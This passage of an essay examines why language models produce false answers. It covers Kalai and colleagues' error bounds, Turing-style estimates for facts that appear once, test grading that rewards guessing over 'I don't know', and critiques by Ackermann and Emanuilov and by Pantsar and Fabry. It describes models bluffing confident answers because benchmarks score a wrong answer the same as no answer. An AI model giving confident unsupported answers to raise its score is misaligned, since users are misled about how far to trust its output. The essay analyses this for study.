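### Telling true statements from false ones

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student who writes a plausible answer to a hard exam question. The word "guess" implies less about a system's mind than "confabulation" does, since people can guess without believing their answer. But it usually implies that the person could have said "I don't know" instead.

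Much of their theory doesn't depend on the comparison. They begin with pretraining, and with a task that seems easier than producing true statements, which is to recognise them. Suppose we take a set of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random, and ask which are which. We can use any language model for this by looking up the probability it gives to each statement. If there are *E* possible errors, we count a statement as valid when its probability is above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

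rate of errors in generating ≥ 2 × (rate of errors in classifying) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. It is the difference between how often statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/*E* appear in its output and how often they appear in its training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

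For example, suppose a model has never come across a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so we classify every date as an error. This misclassifies all the valid statements, which make up half of the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the formula, the model must then be wrong at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%, of the time when it produces a birthday. Its actual error rate is almost exactly the same, since one guess in 365 is right.

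The result applies to any model that learns to match its training text, not just to models that predict one word at a time. It also doesn't depend on the model having beliefs. A model that can't separate true statements from false ones will produce false ones whether or not it has a mind.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. To estimate how many such facts a model will be missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collection are the only ones of their species, the next butterfly caught has about a one in five chance of belonging to a new species.

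Similarly, suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. The text has then probably left out a similar share of the birthdays that might come up later, and a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More exactly, if *s* is the share of facts that appear once and *N* is the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%:

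error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 364 possible wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, this gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. The result assumes error-free training text, but real text contains many mistakes, so real models may do worse.

Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's dissertation, because so many texts mention it. Far fewer texts presumably mention Kalai's, so the researchers would expect an error like the invented title. They would not expect the outdated answer, because a great many reports named the former mayor. Their result also assumes that each question has one fixed answer. They list other causes of error, including questions that differ substantially from anything in the training text. A question about the mayor in December might count as one of these, although its wording is ordinary.

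Models don't have to make such errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of how people write.

### Three points off for a wrong answer

After pretraining, developers could train a model to output "I don't know" when it has no record of a title. Kalai and colleagues think that models still guess partly because of the tests that developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

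They suggest telling the model in the instructions that wrong answers lose points, as some human exams do, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points, a correct one earns 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is above 75%. Someone who is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while someone who is 80% sure would gain 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula, *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 3.)

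OpenAI's SimpleQA results show how much difference this could make. The model that hardly ever declined, o4-mini, got 75% of the questions wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half of them, got 26% wrong. Their scores for every 100 questions would be:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
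| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

The models weren't told of any penalty for wrong answers, so they might have declined to answer more often on a test that had one. Still, a penalty of one-twentieth of a point per wrong answer would have been enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

Grading like this also matters for the dispute about bullshit. A model trained to do well on ordinary tests isn't indifferent to the truth, because only correct answers earn points. But these tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer.

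"Guess" fits the invented title better than "confabulation" because it doesn't imply that the model believed the title. But it leaves out how confident the answer sounded. Someone who says "I'd guess 15 June" has told us not to rely on the date. When Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a birthday only if it knew it, the model output a date and nothing else. They sometimes call such answers bluffs, as we would if a person gave them. But a bluffer intends to seem to know something, so "bluff" implies more about the model's mind than "guess" does.

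The outdated answer isn't a guess in the ordinary sense. If the model's confidence is as high as its repeated answers suggest, it would name the former mayor even on a test that took off 9 points for a mistake. But a careful person who had been away for a year might allow for the election. If incumbents lost one such election in three, that person would have only about a 67% chance of being right, and would do better not to answer if the penalty were 3 points. A model that ignored the election would be overconfident, and we don't usually call an overconfident answer a guess.

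### Can something without beliefs guess?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, think that comparing a model to a student is a category error. A student who guesses knows that she doesn't know the answer and decides to write one anyway. In their view, a language model can't know or be unsure of anything, and it never decides whether to answer. It only calculates which token should come next. They take a low probability to mean that the training text contained few similar passages, not that the model is in doubt. When the training text contains little relevant material, the model fills in something that fits the surrounding pattern.

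If they are right, a model can't guess, so its errors aren't bad guesses. They also conclude that changing the tests won't solve the problem.

Rewards can encourage guessing in a system without beliefs, although Kalai and colleagues use the language of belief at one point. To prove that it is best to answer every question on an ordinary test, they describe the test-taker's beliefs as probabilities about which answers will score. But training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned points before. If invented dates sometimes score and "I don't know" never does, the model will produce more invented dates, whether or not anything inside it resembles a decision.

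A model that must always produce another token can still decline to answer, because "I don't know" is made of tokens too. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this, but they say that the model has only learned to produce those words in contexts like the ones where they appeared in its training data, and that it cannot determine when they are appropriate.

The SimpleQA results count against this. If o4-mini had declined questions at random as often as gpt-5-thinking-mini declined them, its share of correct answers would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, and it gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini. The comparison is imperfect because these are different models and one may have learned more facts, but it suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong. A model that can do this has learned something about the limits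 of its own information, even if we don't want to call it doubt.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also rely on their own earlier experiments with a *Licensing Oracle*, a separate program that checks a model's answers against a database and blocks any it can't confirm. They tested it with questions about American rivers and about philosophers, and no false answers got through. They report that without this check the model went on producing false answers, even with prompts or further training meant to make it decline.

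These experiments show that a good filter works, but not why a model makes the errors it removes. Kalai and colleagues could accept the result, since their own example of a program that never hallucinates relies on a database and declines everything else. They also don't blame tests for all errors. Their pretraining result is that a well-calibrated model will make errors even if it learns from error-free text, before anyone has graded it.

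Ackermann and Emanuilov explain errors by gaps in the training text. This accounts reasonably well for the invented title, but less well for the outdated answer, because there was plenty of text about the mayor. They say a model's "knowledge" is just a strong association between words that often occur together. By that standard, the model "knows" that the former mayor is still in office.

### Just calling it wrong

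Pantsar and Fabry think we should stop looking for a better metaphor. A metaphor is useful if it helps us understand something unfamiliar by comparing it with something we understand better. They describe three ways in which it can fail:

- The two things may be too different, as when someone says that snakes are just big worms.
- There may be no clear way to match the parts of one with the parts of the other, as with "mathematics is poetry".
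- We may not understand the thing we are comparing it to, as with "life is hell".

They think that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" each fail in at least one of these ways. They also worry that some people will take the words literally. Most people know that a thermostat doesn't want anything, but they may be less sure about a chatbot. Someone who thinks it has feelings may trust its advice about a bereavement. Pantsar and Fabry ask what we would lose by calling a chatbot's answer "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong".

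Someone who knows only that chatbots are sometimes "factually incorrect" won't know which precautions to take, because different errors call for different ones. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and Kalai and colleagues think this is partly because a model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as separate letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer by spelling the word out. Spelling things out wouldn't help with the title of Kalai's dissertation, but a search might, or a greater readiness to decline when unsure. That readiness wouldn't prevent the outdated answer about the mayor if the model was already confident. Asking again in a new conversation may reveal that a title was invented, but will probably just produce the former mayor's name again.

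Pantsar and Fabry could answer that ordinary words also make these distinctions. We can call the title "made up" or "unsupported", the answer about the mayor "out of date" and the number of Ds "miscounted". None of these words requires a theory of the mind, and a user learns more from them than from "hallucination".

But they describe only the answer and how it came about. A misprinted date in an encyclopedia is also factually incorrect, even if nobody was mistaken about it. Pantsar and Fabry give good reasons to think that chatbots lack conscious perception, which people need to hallucinate, and memories of their own past, which people need to misremember an event. But they don't show that chatbots can't have beliefs. Their title refers to "chatbot mistakes", and although a mistake can be just a wrong answer, the word often implies that someone was mistaken. If a model did believe that the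 former mayor was still in office, it would literally be mistaken, and calling its answer "factually incorrect" would leave that out.
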